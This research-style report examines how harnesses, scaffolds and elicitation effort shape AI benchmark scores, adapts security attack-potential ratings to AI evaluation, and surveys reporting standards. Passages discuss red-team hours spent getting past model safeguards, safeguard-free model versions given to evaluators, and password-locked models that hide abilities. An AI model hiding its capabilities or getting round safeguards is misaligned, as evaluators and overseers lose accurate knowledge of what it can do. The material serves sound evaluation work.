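ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

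The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness sends back a plain-text history of the game and the model's visible replies, and discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model may write notes to itself in its replies. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features of the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning between turns and uses compaction to summarise old turns.

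| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
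| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. Even with reasoning off, it scored 34 points higher than the Standard harness did at maximum reasoning. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but luck is very unlikely to explain gaps this large at all six settings.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, had already argued that the test should measure a model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system designed for these games. As an extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

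The paper also describes harnesses that hired researchers built around three of the public games. With one of these, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on BP35. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games, so the harness helped on one new game and not on another. This only partly fits the foundation's conclusion that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. An evaluator who inherits a scaffold still needs to know which tasks its makers tuned it on, because it may already be overfitted to the test.

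This objection to specialised harnesses applies less to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI also uses those memory features in its ordinary products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because they match how people use the model. The company has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gain in points.

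A model's scores under two different harnesses can both be legitimate, but comparing one model's score under one harness with another model's score under the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra, the newer model, look 92 points better. The difference is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

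If ARC Prize counted only new work, it would report very little effort for switching on the memory features, although they added 37 points to Astra's best score. To count all past work, it would need to know what OpenAI spent on building those features and training models to use them. ARC Prize instead labels the results from the two harnesses and reports them separately. Its testing policy states that the harnesses are used to answer different questions. This is the with-and-without convention, except that the baseline is a minimal harness rather than no harness.

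### Which part of a scaffold gets the credit

The Standard harness also contains some inherited effort. The system prompt in the April 2026 paper tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn. By late September, the prompt explicitly invited the model to include anything it wanted to remember. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested how much that invitation matters with Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games.

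| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 72 |

With summaries in place, removing one sentence from the prompt lowered the score by 27 points. The result of a with-and-without comparison also depends on what else the scaffold contains. Keeping the earlier reasoning added 36 points to a harness that had neither notes nor reasoning, but replacing notes with that reasoning added only 9. An evaluator could report either number as the value of the developer's memory feature.

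Lencevicius emphasises that these numbers are shaky. Each mean comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the same harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. In the harness with neither notes nor reasoning, one game's original run scored 71 but failed for technical reasons, and its replacement scored 18. Counting the original run would reduce the gain from keeping the reasoning from 36 points to 22. Lencevicius also raised the summary length limit partway through, and chose games with a large known gap between the harnesses.

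A second experiment in the same paper shows more clearly when memory matters. In 200 artificial episodes, a small OpenAI model needed a fact that had dropped out of its history. It succeeded every time when it could look the fact up again, and 7.5% of the time when it couldn't, about the same as guessing. A scaffold's memory features may therefore help little on a programming task, where the agent can reopen a file, and a lot in a game where it has to remember what it worked out earlier.

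### Do the developers' own scaffolds do better?

METR's time-horizon estimates mostly use two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. Before each action, Triframe prompts one copy of the model for advice, others to propose actions, and further copies to rate the proposals. Companies have put far more work into coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so readers might expect METR's scaffolds to understate what the models can do.

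METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear sign that models have longer time horizons with Claude Code or Codex than with ReAct or Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Earlier checks with three other models hadn't shown major improvements either.

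People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, so much of the work that went into them wasn't aimed at evaluations. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to respond. The scaffolds also took some work to set up. METR added messages about the remaining tokens, made the software retry timed-out requests, and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. METR thinks further small changes could moderately improve the results.

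Other comparisons find large differences between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro on which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Six leading models tested with the standard scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice among the best models.

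*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a revised version of that benchmark, suggests the opposite. It tested three models with three scaffolds each. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, the model 2.7%, and the task itself 32%. The first two percentages look small because single runs vary so much. If half of all runs succeed, they correspond to standard deviations of about 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. A badly chosen baseline could explain part of the disagreement, since all three scaffolds in this study may have been good ones.

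### Free to download, expensive to run

An inherited scaffold also determines much of the running effort. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing agent configurations and found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. The article attributes the spread to the choice of scaffold, but token prices would account for part of it if the configurations also used different models. The article lists two models whose input token prices differ 150-fold.

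The same problem affects a comparison of two web-browsing agents in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). One agent cost $1,577 and the other about a ninth as much, and their accuracies were two points apart. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three public scaffolds with the same two models on 50 command-line tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

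That ratio may be too high, because Goose may have left out repeated input that OpenCode counted. With one of the models, Goose's total works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn, and an agent that rereads its whole history at every turn would normally need far more. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as a possible contributor but consider the ratio robust. The differences were much smaller in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with all three.

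An hour spent downloading a scaffold may commit an evaluation team to using many more tokens. A report that counts only new work should still include all the tokens used in the final test, even those used by software that others wrote.

### Effort already inside the model

Some inherited effort is built into the model during training. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. When an evaluator switches on the same features, much of the gain may come from that training. The training isn't strictly elicitation, because it happened before the model was finished, but it can save evaluators a lot of elicitation work.

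The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that the best general ideas for scaffolds will be built into models. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first applied to GPT-3 as a technique and OpenAI later built into o1. Evaluators no longer have to write worked examples to get this benefit, so they spend fewer hours, although the total effort behind the score may have grown greatly.

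Developers don't all train their models for the same scaffolds, so a shared scaffold can suit one model much better than another. *PLE* (2026) tested models on 85 engineering tasks with up to seven scaffolds. Switching from one scaffold to another lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 50.6% to 49.9% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 43.2% to 31.1%. Training is one possible reason for Argon's larger drop, and a technical fault in the connection between Argon and the second scaffold is another.

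*Singularity-Bench* (2026) has AI models build scaffolds for other models. In a comparison on only five tasks, a scaffold built by Opus 5.5 raised MiniMax M3's average score from 0.11 with Claude Code to 0.34, but GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse with it than with Claude Code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), the choice of scaffold changed one Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 points on a test for general-purpose assistants. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the choice of scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

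An evaluator can test each model both in a shared scaffold and in the one its developer recommends. The gap between the two scores shows how much the recommended scaffold helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training, because developers also adapt their scaffolds to their models. A cleaner test would compare two versions of a model, only one of which had been trained for the scaffold. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex come close to this. METR's comparison used only GPT-5, and its author thought that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex, but that the improvement probably wouldn't more than double the time horizon.

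Sometimes a shared scaffold isn't possible. In *PLE*, Grok 4.7 ran only in its developer's own scaffold, so nobody can tell from its 32.0% score how much the scaffold contributed. GPT-6 Astra also has a result in only one scaffold, where it scored 48.3%, while Opus 5.5 has seven results. Ranking each model by its best score puts Opus 2.3 points ahead of Astra, partly because Opus had seven chances to get a high score. In the one scaffold that both models used, Opus leads by 1.0 point.

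## Can security ratings of attack effort be adapted to AI evaluations?

To judge how well a smartcard or firewall resists attack, security evaluators have long rated the effort an attack would need, which can combine months of work, rare skills, secret documents and expensive equipment. Under the Common Criteria standard, they assign points to each of these and add them up to get a total called the attack potential. These factors suit elicitation fairly well, but the point values would need new evidence before anyone could rely on them for AI.

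### How attack potential works

Common Criteria gives developers a shared language for stating what a product must protect, as atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains. A laboratory tests the product against that statement, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The developer also declares how strong an attacker the product should resist.

Laboratories score attacks on five factors, using a table from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Elapsed time covers finding a weakness, developing an attack and carrying it out. Expertise is general skill, such as familiarity with a type of product or with cryptography. Knowledge of the target is information about the particular product, from public documents to secrets that only a few of the developer's staff know. The window of opportunity is the access an attacker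 needs, in time and in number of copies of the product. Equipment ranges from free downloads to specially made machines or software.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
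| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0–9 points is Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. If a developer claims that a product resists attackers with High potential and the laboratory breaks it with a 21-point attack, the product fails. The table has no row for motivation, although a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire more skill and better equipment.

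### Scoring an elicitation campaign

Suppose that an expert spends three weeks getting a model to break into a test network. The expert has some information that the model's developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, has easy access to the model, and uses an ordinary computer and free software. The total is

4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 14,

which is just enough for Moderate. The next table changes one factor at a time.

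| Change to the campaign | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Moderate |
| Two weeks instead of three | 12 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Three months instead of three weeks | 20 | High |
| A layman instead of an expert | 8 | Basic |
| Experts in several different fields | 16 | Moderate |
| Only public knowledge of the model | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Critical knowledge of the model | 22 | High |
| Unlimited access | 13 | Enhanced-Basic |
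| Moderate access | 17 | Moderate |
| Bespoke equipment | 21 | High |

"Easy" access probably doesn't fit this campaign. The methodology defines it as needing the product for less than a day, so the expert would have to prepare nearly everything on another model first. Three weeks of work on the model itself requires "moderate" access, which covers anything under a month and raises the total to 17. If the model is open-weight, the expert can download it and work undisturbed, and the total falls to 13. The same three weeks of work can therefore fall into different bands depending on how the developer released the model.

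Scores like the layman's 8 points may soon be common. If somebody with no training has an off-the-shelf coding agent do the work in three weeks, an evaluator could treat the agent as standard equipment and score the person as a layman, for a total of 8. An evaluator who counts the agent's skill as expertise would keep the total at 14. The methodology notes that freely distributed attack tools can make up for a lack of expertise, which supports the lower total, but it wasn't written with agents in mind.

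The table also has no factor for the number of people. Several proficient people still count as proficient, and "multiple experts" applies only when separate steps need experts in different fields. Suppose six experts in the same field finish the campaign in one week. At 40 hours each, they put in 240 hours and score 1 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11. The single expert put in 120 hours and scores 14. Twice the labour gets a lower rating because elapsed time is calendar time, so attack potential can't replace engineer-hours.

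### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators use a different table. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates identification from exploitation. Identification is the effort of creating an attack and demonstrating that it works. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another card. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation, using a step-by-step script from the first attacker.

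Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of an attacker who extracts an encryption key from a secure chip by statistically analyzing data such as its power consumption.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
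| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The 26 points fall in ENISA's band of 25 to 30, which is for products that resist attackers with Moderate potential. The second attacker doesn't need an expert's skill or secret knowledge, because the script contains what the first attacker learned.

Identification resembles development effort, and exploitation resembles running effort. By ENISA's table, the invented campaign scores 3 + 5 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 11 for identification. If the expert leaves a script that a layman can run in an afternoon, exploitation adds 3 points for time and 2 for standard equipment, for a total of 16. If each repetition takes a proficient person two or three weeks, exploitation adds 10, for a total of 21. The identification score alone measures how hard the result was to get the first time, but not how easily others could repeat it.

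Running effort resembles exploitation but is counted differently. It recurs for every task, while smartcard evaluators add exploitation once, however many cards an attacker might break. Exploitation is also mostly a person's time, skill and equipment, whereas running effort in an AI test is mostly tokens. ENISA allows no exploitation points if identification reveals a master key that every card shares. The nearest equivalent in AI is a published fine-tuned model. Anyone can download it without repeating the training, but they still pay for its computation on every task.

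ENISA's treatment of reused work is more directly useful because it addresses inherited effort. When evaluators invent a new type of attack and later apply it to other products, they count its development time toward the score only until a date set by the certification body. Complex private software can count as bespoke equipment or as the time and expertise that went into it, while software that anyone can download counts as standard equipment. Under the general table, an elicitation campaign with a private scaffold might therefore score 21, but only 14 once the scaffold was public. The lower score is right for estimating what an attacker would have to do now, but it would be misleading as a record of how much work the scaffold took.

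### Effort needed and effort spent

An attack potential describes what an attack requires, which may differ a lot from what the evaluators spent. ENISA asks evaluators to estimate how long the minimum attack path would take, and notes that this may differ from the time they spent. The rating should also reflect how difficult the attack would be for people outside the laboratory, who lack its private procedures.

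The engineer who tuned a set-up for 70 hours over ten cycles may have made only two changes that helped. Someone who went straight to those two would need about 14 hours. A team reporting its elicitation effort should state 70 hours, since nobody knew beforehand which changes would work. An estimate of the minimum path would be closer to 14 hours, plus some time to find the right changes.

Smartcard certification has a separate figure for the laboratory's work. ENISA expects testing to take about three person-months for a new chip at the highest level, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. Laboratories may deviate from these figures if they give the certification body a reason. The European standard EN 17640 goes further by defining skill levels for evaluators and estimating units of work for each task, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation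 methodology for ICT products* (2022). This approach is probably a closer model for AI evaluators than attack potential, because it counts the evaluators' own effort.

Evaluators can also have advantages that an attacker would lack. For example, a chip developer may give the laboratory "open samples", on which it can switch off some of the protections. ENISA has evaluators calculate the rating twice in this case. The first calculation rates the attack as they performed it, adding as many as 9 points for the sample, depending on how tightly the developer controls it. The second estimates what an attacker would need without the sample. The lower total normally counts, though an attack can be "not practical" if nobody could carry it out without the sample.

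AI developers sometimes give evaluators a version of a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a developer shares such a version with only a few trusted organisations. One of them gets its result in five days and estimates that it would take three weeks with the public version. ENISA's table gives the fast route 2 points for time and 5 for using the restricted version, and gives the slow route 3 points for time. If nothing else differs, the slow route gets the lower rating, although it takes about four times as long. Reporting both routes would also separate the hours spent getting past safeguards from the hours spent eliciting the model's abilities.

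### Work factors and safes

A much older measure compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this effort the work factor. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. A person at a terminal who guesses once every five seconds would need about 13 days on average to find the right password. A computer that makes a million guesses a second could try them all in less than half a second.

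Evaluators can calculate a work factor for running effort in the same way. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and uses a million tokens, a success takes 20 attempts and 20 million tokens on average. At $2 per million tokens, a success costs $40 on average, which evaluators can compare with an attacker's budget.

The calculation requires a known set-up with a known success rate, so it doesn't work for development effort. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that attackers often have to search for an error in how a protection was built, and that it is very hard to estimate how long this will take. The same is true of searching for a better scaffold, so a team can state how long it has searched but can't calculate how much longer it would need.

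Safes are rated by how much attack effort they withstand. Under the American standard UL 687, testers attack a safe with a specified class of tools for a specified net working time, which excludes rests and tool changes. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools, drills and similar equipment. A TL-30 safe must withstand 30 minutes, and the testers may also use cutting wheels and power saws. For a TRTL-30 safe, they may add cutting torches.

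An AI team could report a negative result in the same form, such as "no success in 200 hours of active work, with a public scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt." If the team counted only net working time, the engineer in the tuning example would report 70 hours rather than 120, because the 50 hours of waiting wouldn't count. Readers couldn't infer from such a result how much effort would have been enough, just as they can't infer from a TL-30 rating that the safe would open after 31 minutes.

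Attack potential is hard to apply to negative results because there is no successful attack to score. A Common Criteria certificate does rest partly on the laboratory's failure to find attacks, but its value then depends on how well the laboratory looked. For AI, the rating used for safes includes too little information about how well the testers looked. It has no separate entry for their skill, and its classes of tools would need dates because a "public scaffold" from 2024 is much weaker than one from 2026.

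### Skill and access count, but at what rate?

The main advantage of attack potential is that it covers skill and access as well as time. Two teams may each report 120 hours over three weeks, even though one is an experienced agent engineer with the developer's private documentation and the other is a newcomer with a public manual. They differ by 9 points in the general table. Readers should know about this difference because results can vary so much between elicitors. Access also matters because a team with a model's parameters can fine-tune it freely, while a team using the developer's servers can do only what the developer permits.

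The methodology also recognises that expertise or equipment can replace time, but its points imply exchange rates that are hard to defend. Using a proficient person instead of an expert lowers the score by 3 points. Extending a one-month attack to two months adds 3 points, so one month of an expert's work scores the same as two months of a proficient person's. But one day of an expert's work scores higher than two weeks of a proficient person's. No known fact about elicitation suggests that the value of expertise falls from more than a factor of 14 to a factor of 2 as projects get longer.

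Common Criteria warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its worked example is also inconsistent. An attacker guesses a code with 5,026 possibilities at one guess a minute, which takes 42 hours on average. The example gives this a total of 1 and describes it as too low for a Basic rating, but Basic starts at 0 in the band table. The example also assumes easy access without adding the 1 point for it.

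The car industry uses a variant that also has official backing but has different steps for elapsed time. An attack of up to one month scores 4 points, as in the general table, but one from one to six months scores 17. If the invented campaign takes five weeks instead of three, its Common Criteria total rises from 14 to 17 and stays Moderate. Under the car standard, its total rises from 14 to 27, and the attack's feasibility drops from "medium" to "very low".

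*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) found that the car version can give the same attack any of its four ratings. In its example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software. The rating depends on whether somebody has already published the method, and on whether the attacker owns the car or has to remove a part from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed. Publication changed the points for time and expertise by up to 16, and the type of attacker changed the points for access by up to 10, while the band for medium feasibility is only 6 points wide.

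Part of that spread is legitimate, because an attack becomes easier after publication. The smartcard table handles this better by scoring the first attacker and the follower separately. But Breier and Hou cite complaints from within the industry that different analysts reach inconsistent results, especially on the window of opportunity. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort for machine-learning models in automated driving.

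A total also doesn't show how much each factor contributed. A layman who works for two months with sensitive information and unlimited access scores 7 + 0 + 7 + 0 + 0 = 14, the same as the invented expert. An AI developer worried about leaks would want to know which of the two cases it faces. Listing the five levels keeps that information and avoids the exchange rates, but provides no single number for ranking campaigns.

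### Attacks succeed or fail, but scores are graded

An attack on a smartcard either reveals the key or doesn't, but an elicitation campaign usually ends with a score such as 51%, which more effort might have raised to 55%. Evaluators would therefore have to choose a target score before they could rate the effort of reaching it.

The reference elicitor from the discussion of skill reached 40% after 10 hours, 50% after 40 hours and 55% after 160 hours. If a week is 40 hours and the other factors are the same as in the invented campaign, the totals are 11, 11 and 14. The first two results get the same total, although the second took four times as long, because the general table groups together all times of more than a day and up to a week. A plot of score against hours would show the difference.

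The method suits tests with a clear end point better. For example, a team either breaks through all of AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, or it doesn't. But a model may succeed in only one run out of ten, so the team would have to decide whether one success is enough or the attack has to work reliably. ENISA faces a milder form of this problem with attacks that destroy many cards before one works, and it gives extra points for the number of cards an attacker needs. The equivalent in an AI test would be points for the number of attempts.

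### Bands made for other products

The bands reflect experience with particular products. According to a presentation by the evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI, smartcards got their own table partly because attacks on them develop extremely quickly and powerful attacks aren't necessarily costly. Both reasons apply to elicitation, where a fix that takes little effort can raise a score sharply. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) provides another version for larger devices.

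Even adapting the ratings from smartcards to internet-connected devices causes problems. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, notes that remote attacks on connected devices matter much more than physical ones, that developers patch these devices regularly, and that an attack that spreads to many of them is catastrophic. A model on a developer's servers is more like these devices than a smartcard. The developer can change it overnight, and a technique that works for one user may work for all of them.

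ENISA's price limits for equipment show how hard it would be to choose new boundaries. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, and anything over €200,000 is bespoke. Most elicitation teams rent computation by the token instead of buying equipment. If evaluators applied the same limits to token spending, a campaign that cost €20,000 one year could count as standard the next if token prices halved. ENISA expects to revise its tables as computing power grows and tools get cheaper, but AI evaluators would have to revise theirs much more often.

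To calibrate bands for elicitation, someone would have to score many recorded campaigns and compare the total scores with what people of known skill and resources could reproduce. Few teams record enough for this.

### Existing proposals for AI

Researchers have already applied parts of attack potential to AI systems. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) rates attacks on a self-driving car's cameras and image-processing software. It assigns points for knowledge according to how much the attacker knows about the system, from everything ("white-box") to nothing ("black-box"). It leaves out elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware, so the total gives little indication of how long an attacker would have to work.

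*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) similarly classifies attacks by the access and knowledge they require, such as access to the training data or the ability to query the model. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) also uses the attacker's knowledge as a criterion. It recommends assuming full knowledge to estimate the worst case, but warns that researchers have often misapplied white-box attacks and might get wrong results, so they need extra tests of the attack itself. Elicitation can fail in the same way, because a team with full access to a model may still use a faulty scaffold.

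All of this work concerns attackers who want an AI system to make mistakes, reveal information or stop working. No published proposal appears to use attack potential to rate the effort of eliciting a model's abilities in an evaluation.

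## What do reporting standards ask for, and what do evaluation reports disclose?

Reporting standards mostly call for the details another team would need to repeat a test, such as the prompts, the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts. They rarely call for the number of engineer-hours spent on elicitation. Most public results leave out even the token limit.

The table compares three sets of requirements. STREAM applies to developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, and the International Network's guidance applies to automated tests of models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that collects test results from many sources and flags missing details. The last column covers only the database's minimum set of fields for repeating a test.

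| Unit | STREAM | International Network | Evaluation Cards, minimum fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours | Suggested only for attempts to get past safeguards | Not listed | None |
| Tokens | Limit on tokens or time, for full credit | Reasoning effort; token counts among the log data | Token limit; for agents, also the limits on the run |
| Attempts | Sampling method at minimum; number of runs for full credit | Number of trials per question | None |
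| Iterations | How the team designed its prompts, for full credit | Each change, its reason and its effect | None |
| Fine-tuning data | Description of the dataset, for full credit | Not listed | None |
| Scaffold | Required at minimum | Agent tests are outside its scope | Required for agents |

### How STREAM grades elicitation

STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the minimum, and nothing otherwise. The three criteria on elicitation cover which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, and what the evaluators did to bring out the model's abilities.

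To earn half a point for its elicitation methods, a report must list them for each test, including the prompting style, the sampling method, and any tools or scaffold. The full point requires much more detail, including the fine-tuning dataset and the limits on tokens or time, so a report can omit those limits and still earn half a point.

In the invented example text, such limits let a reader calculate the most tokens the model can write per question. The developer generates five answers to each question, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and up to three more if the first five score poorly. The maximum is therefore 8 × 16,384 = 131,072 tokens. A reader can also see that the developer keeps the answer that scores highest, whereas a user who can't score the answers might choose a worse one.

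STREAM also asks for results under other test conditions, or an explanation of why there are none. In another invented example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard set-up, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with that scaffolding plus higher token limits and the best of five answers. The last increase, of 11.1 points, comes from two changes made together, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed without another test condition that includes only one of them.

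The elicitation criteria include time spent only as a suggested way to describe how hard a team tried to get past safeguards. In the example text, a red team develops 89 techniques in 240 hours, or about 2.7 hours per technique. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting either alone, because a team that produces 89 techniques in that time has probably relied heavily on known methods, while one that produces three may have done original research.

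STREAM doesn't ask for a similar figure for elicitation in general. The 2,080 engineer-hours worked out earlier come from STREAM's example text, which often includes more than the standard requires. The standard does ask how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release. A report could therefore meet every criterion and say that staff had five days to interpret the results, without revealing whether they had spent hours or months on elicitation.

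Under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts, even if the developer has published the rest elsewhere. The exception is open-source scaffolds, which a report can name instead of describing. This is a sensible way to handle inherited effort, but readers also need the version number if the scaffold has changed since the test.

STREAM grades how well a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A team that spent one afternoon on prompts could get full marks if it described that work well. STREAM is designed this way so that outside readers can judge for themselves whether the work was good enough.

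### Reporting the search for a better set-up

METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to explain every test run that fell short of the best possible score, list any warning signs, and make two declarations. The first is that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, which METR explains as a belief that another team probably couldn't raise the test score by much. The second is that any safety margin is large enough to cover improvements from further elicitation, time or scale. The guidelines don't ask for a total of hours, tokens or iterations in the final report.

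The declarations are hard to interpret without some measure of effort. A team that stopped after one day may honestly declare that it knows of no easy improvement, because it has barely looked for one. The same declaration is more convincing after 500 hours and 40 iterations, though a team can also spend 500 hours trying the wrong methods.

METR recommends checking the elicitation procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. It also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model. If evaluators can't recover an ability they know the model has, their elicitation is probably too weak, however many hours they spent on it. Recovering the ability is weaker evidence that the elicitation is strong enough, since abilities hidden by a password may be unusually easy to recover.

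Another team can also test the first declaration later by trying to improve the score. For example, Palisade spent five weeks applying well-known techniques to InterCode-CTF and nearly doubled the number of tasks that GPT-4o solved. An evaluator who had stopped at Palisade's starting set-up and declared that no easy improvement was available would have been wrong.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to log each iteration, record the settings they discarded and explain their final choice. It also asks them to keep full logs, label each log as coming from a debugging, development or final run, and note the exact version of the code.

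With logs like these, a team could work out how many development tokens and iterations it used, even long after the test. But the guidance doesn't call for reporting these totals, so readers may still see only the final run.

The guidance also asks evaluators to name the company whose servers ran the model. Some providers run a model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context window, which can reduce its performance. Two teams could therefore get different scores with the same model, prompt and number of tokens.

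AISI's elicitation protocol, which the guidance cites for more detail, mainly covers how to run the experiments. AISI shares failed experiments internally, but outside readers learn nothing from this unless AISI also publishes the results.

### What governments ask for

In the United States, the main guidance is voluntary and still a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the first version of the guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still linking to that version in July.

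Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft includes cost control among its principles for designing a test because higher reasoning effort can inflate performance. A high-effort score does overstate the performance a business would get from a cheap, low-effort setting. But a low-effort score would mislead someone estimating what an attacker could do, so both readers need to know which setting the test used.

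The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results increasingly inform regulatory compliance, third-party credentialing and insurance. An insurer comparing two models could easily mistake a difference in token budgets for a difference in ability.

The EU's code of practice has more legal weight, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it isn't due to a fault in the test, externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if other people can get the same result.

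The code's minimum of 20 business days is unusual because it quantifies evaluators' time, though in calendar time rather than engineer-hours.

Canada's industry department, ISED, published a more general list, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, as part of the International Network's work. It asks evaluators to share at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest, but it names no unit of elicitation effort.

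ISED also recommends confidence intervals for nearly all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were on the test but not for the quality of the elicitation, so another team with a better scaffold might score 95% on the same 100 questions. A reader who treats the interval as the whole uncertainty will be too confident about what the model can't do.

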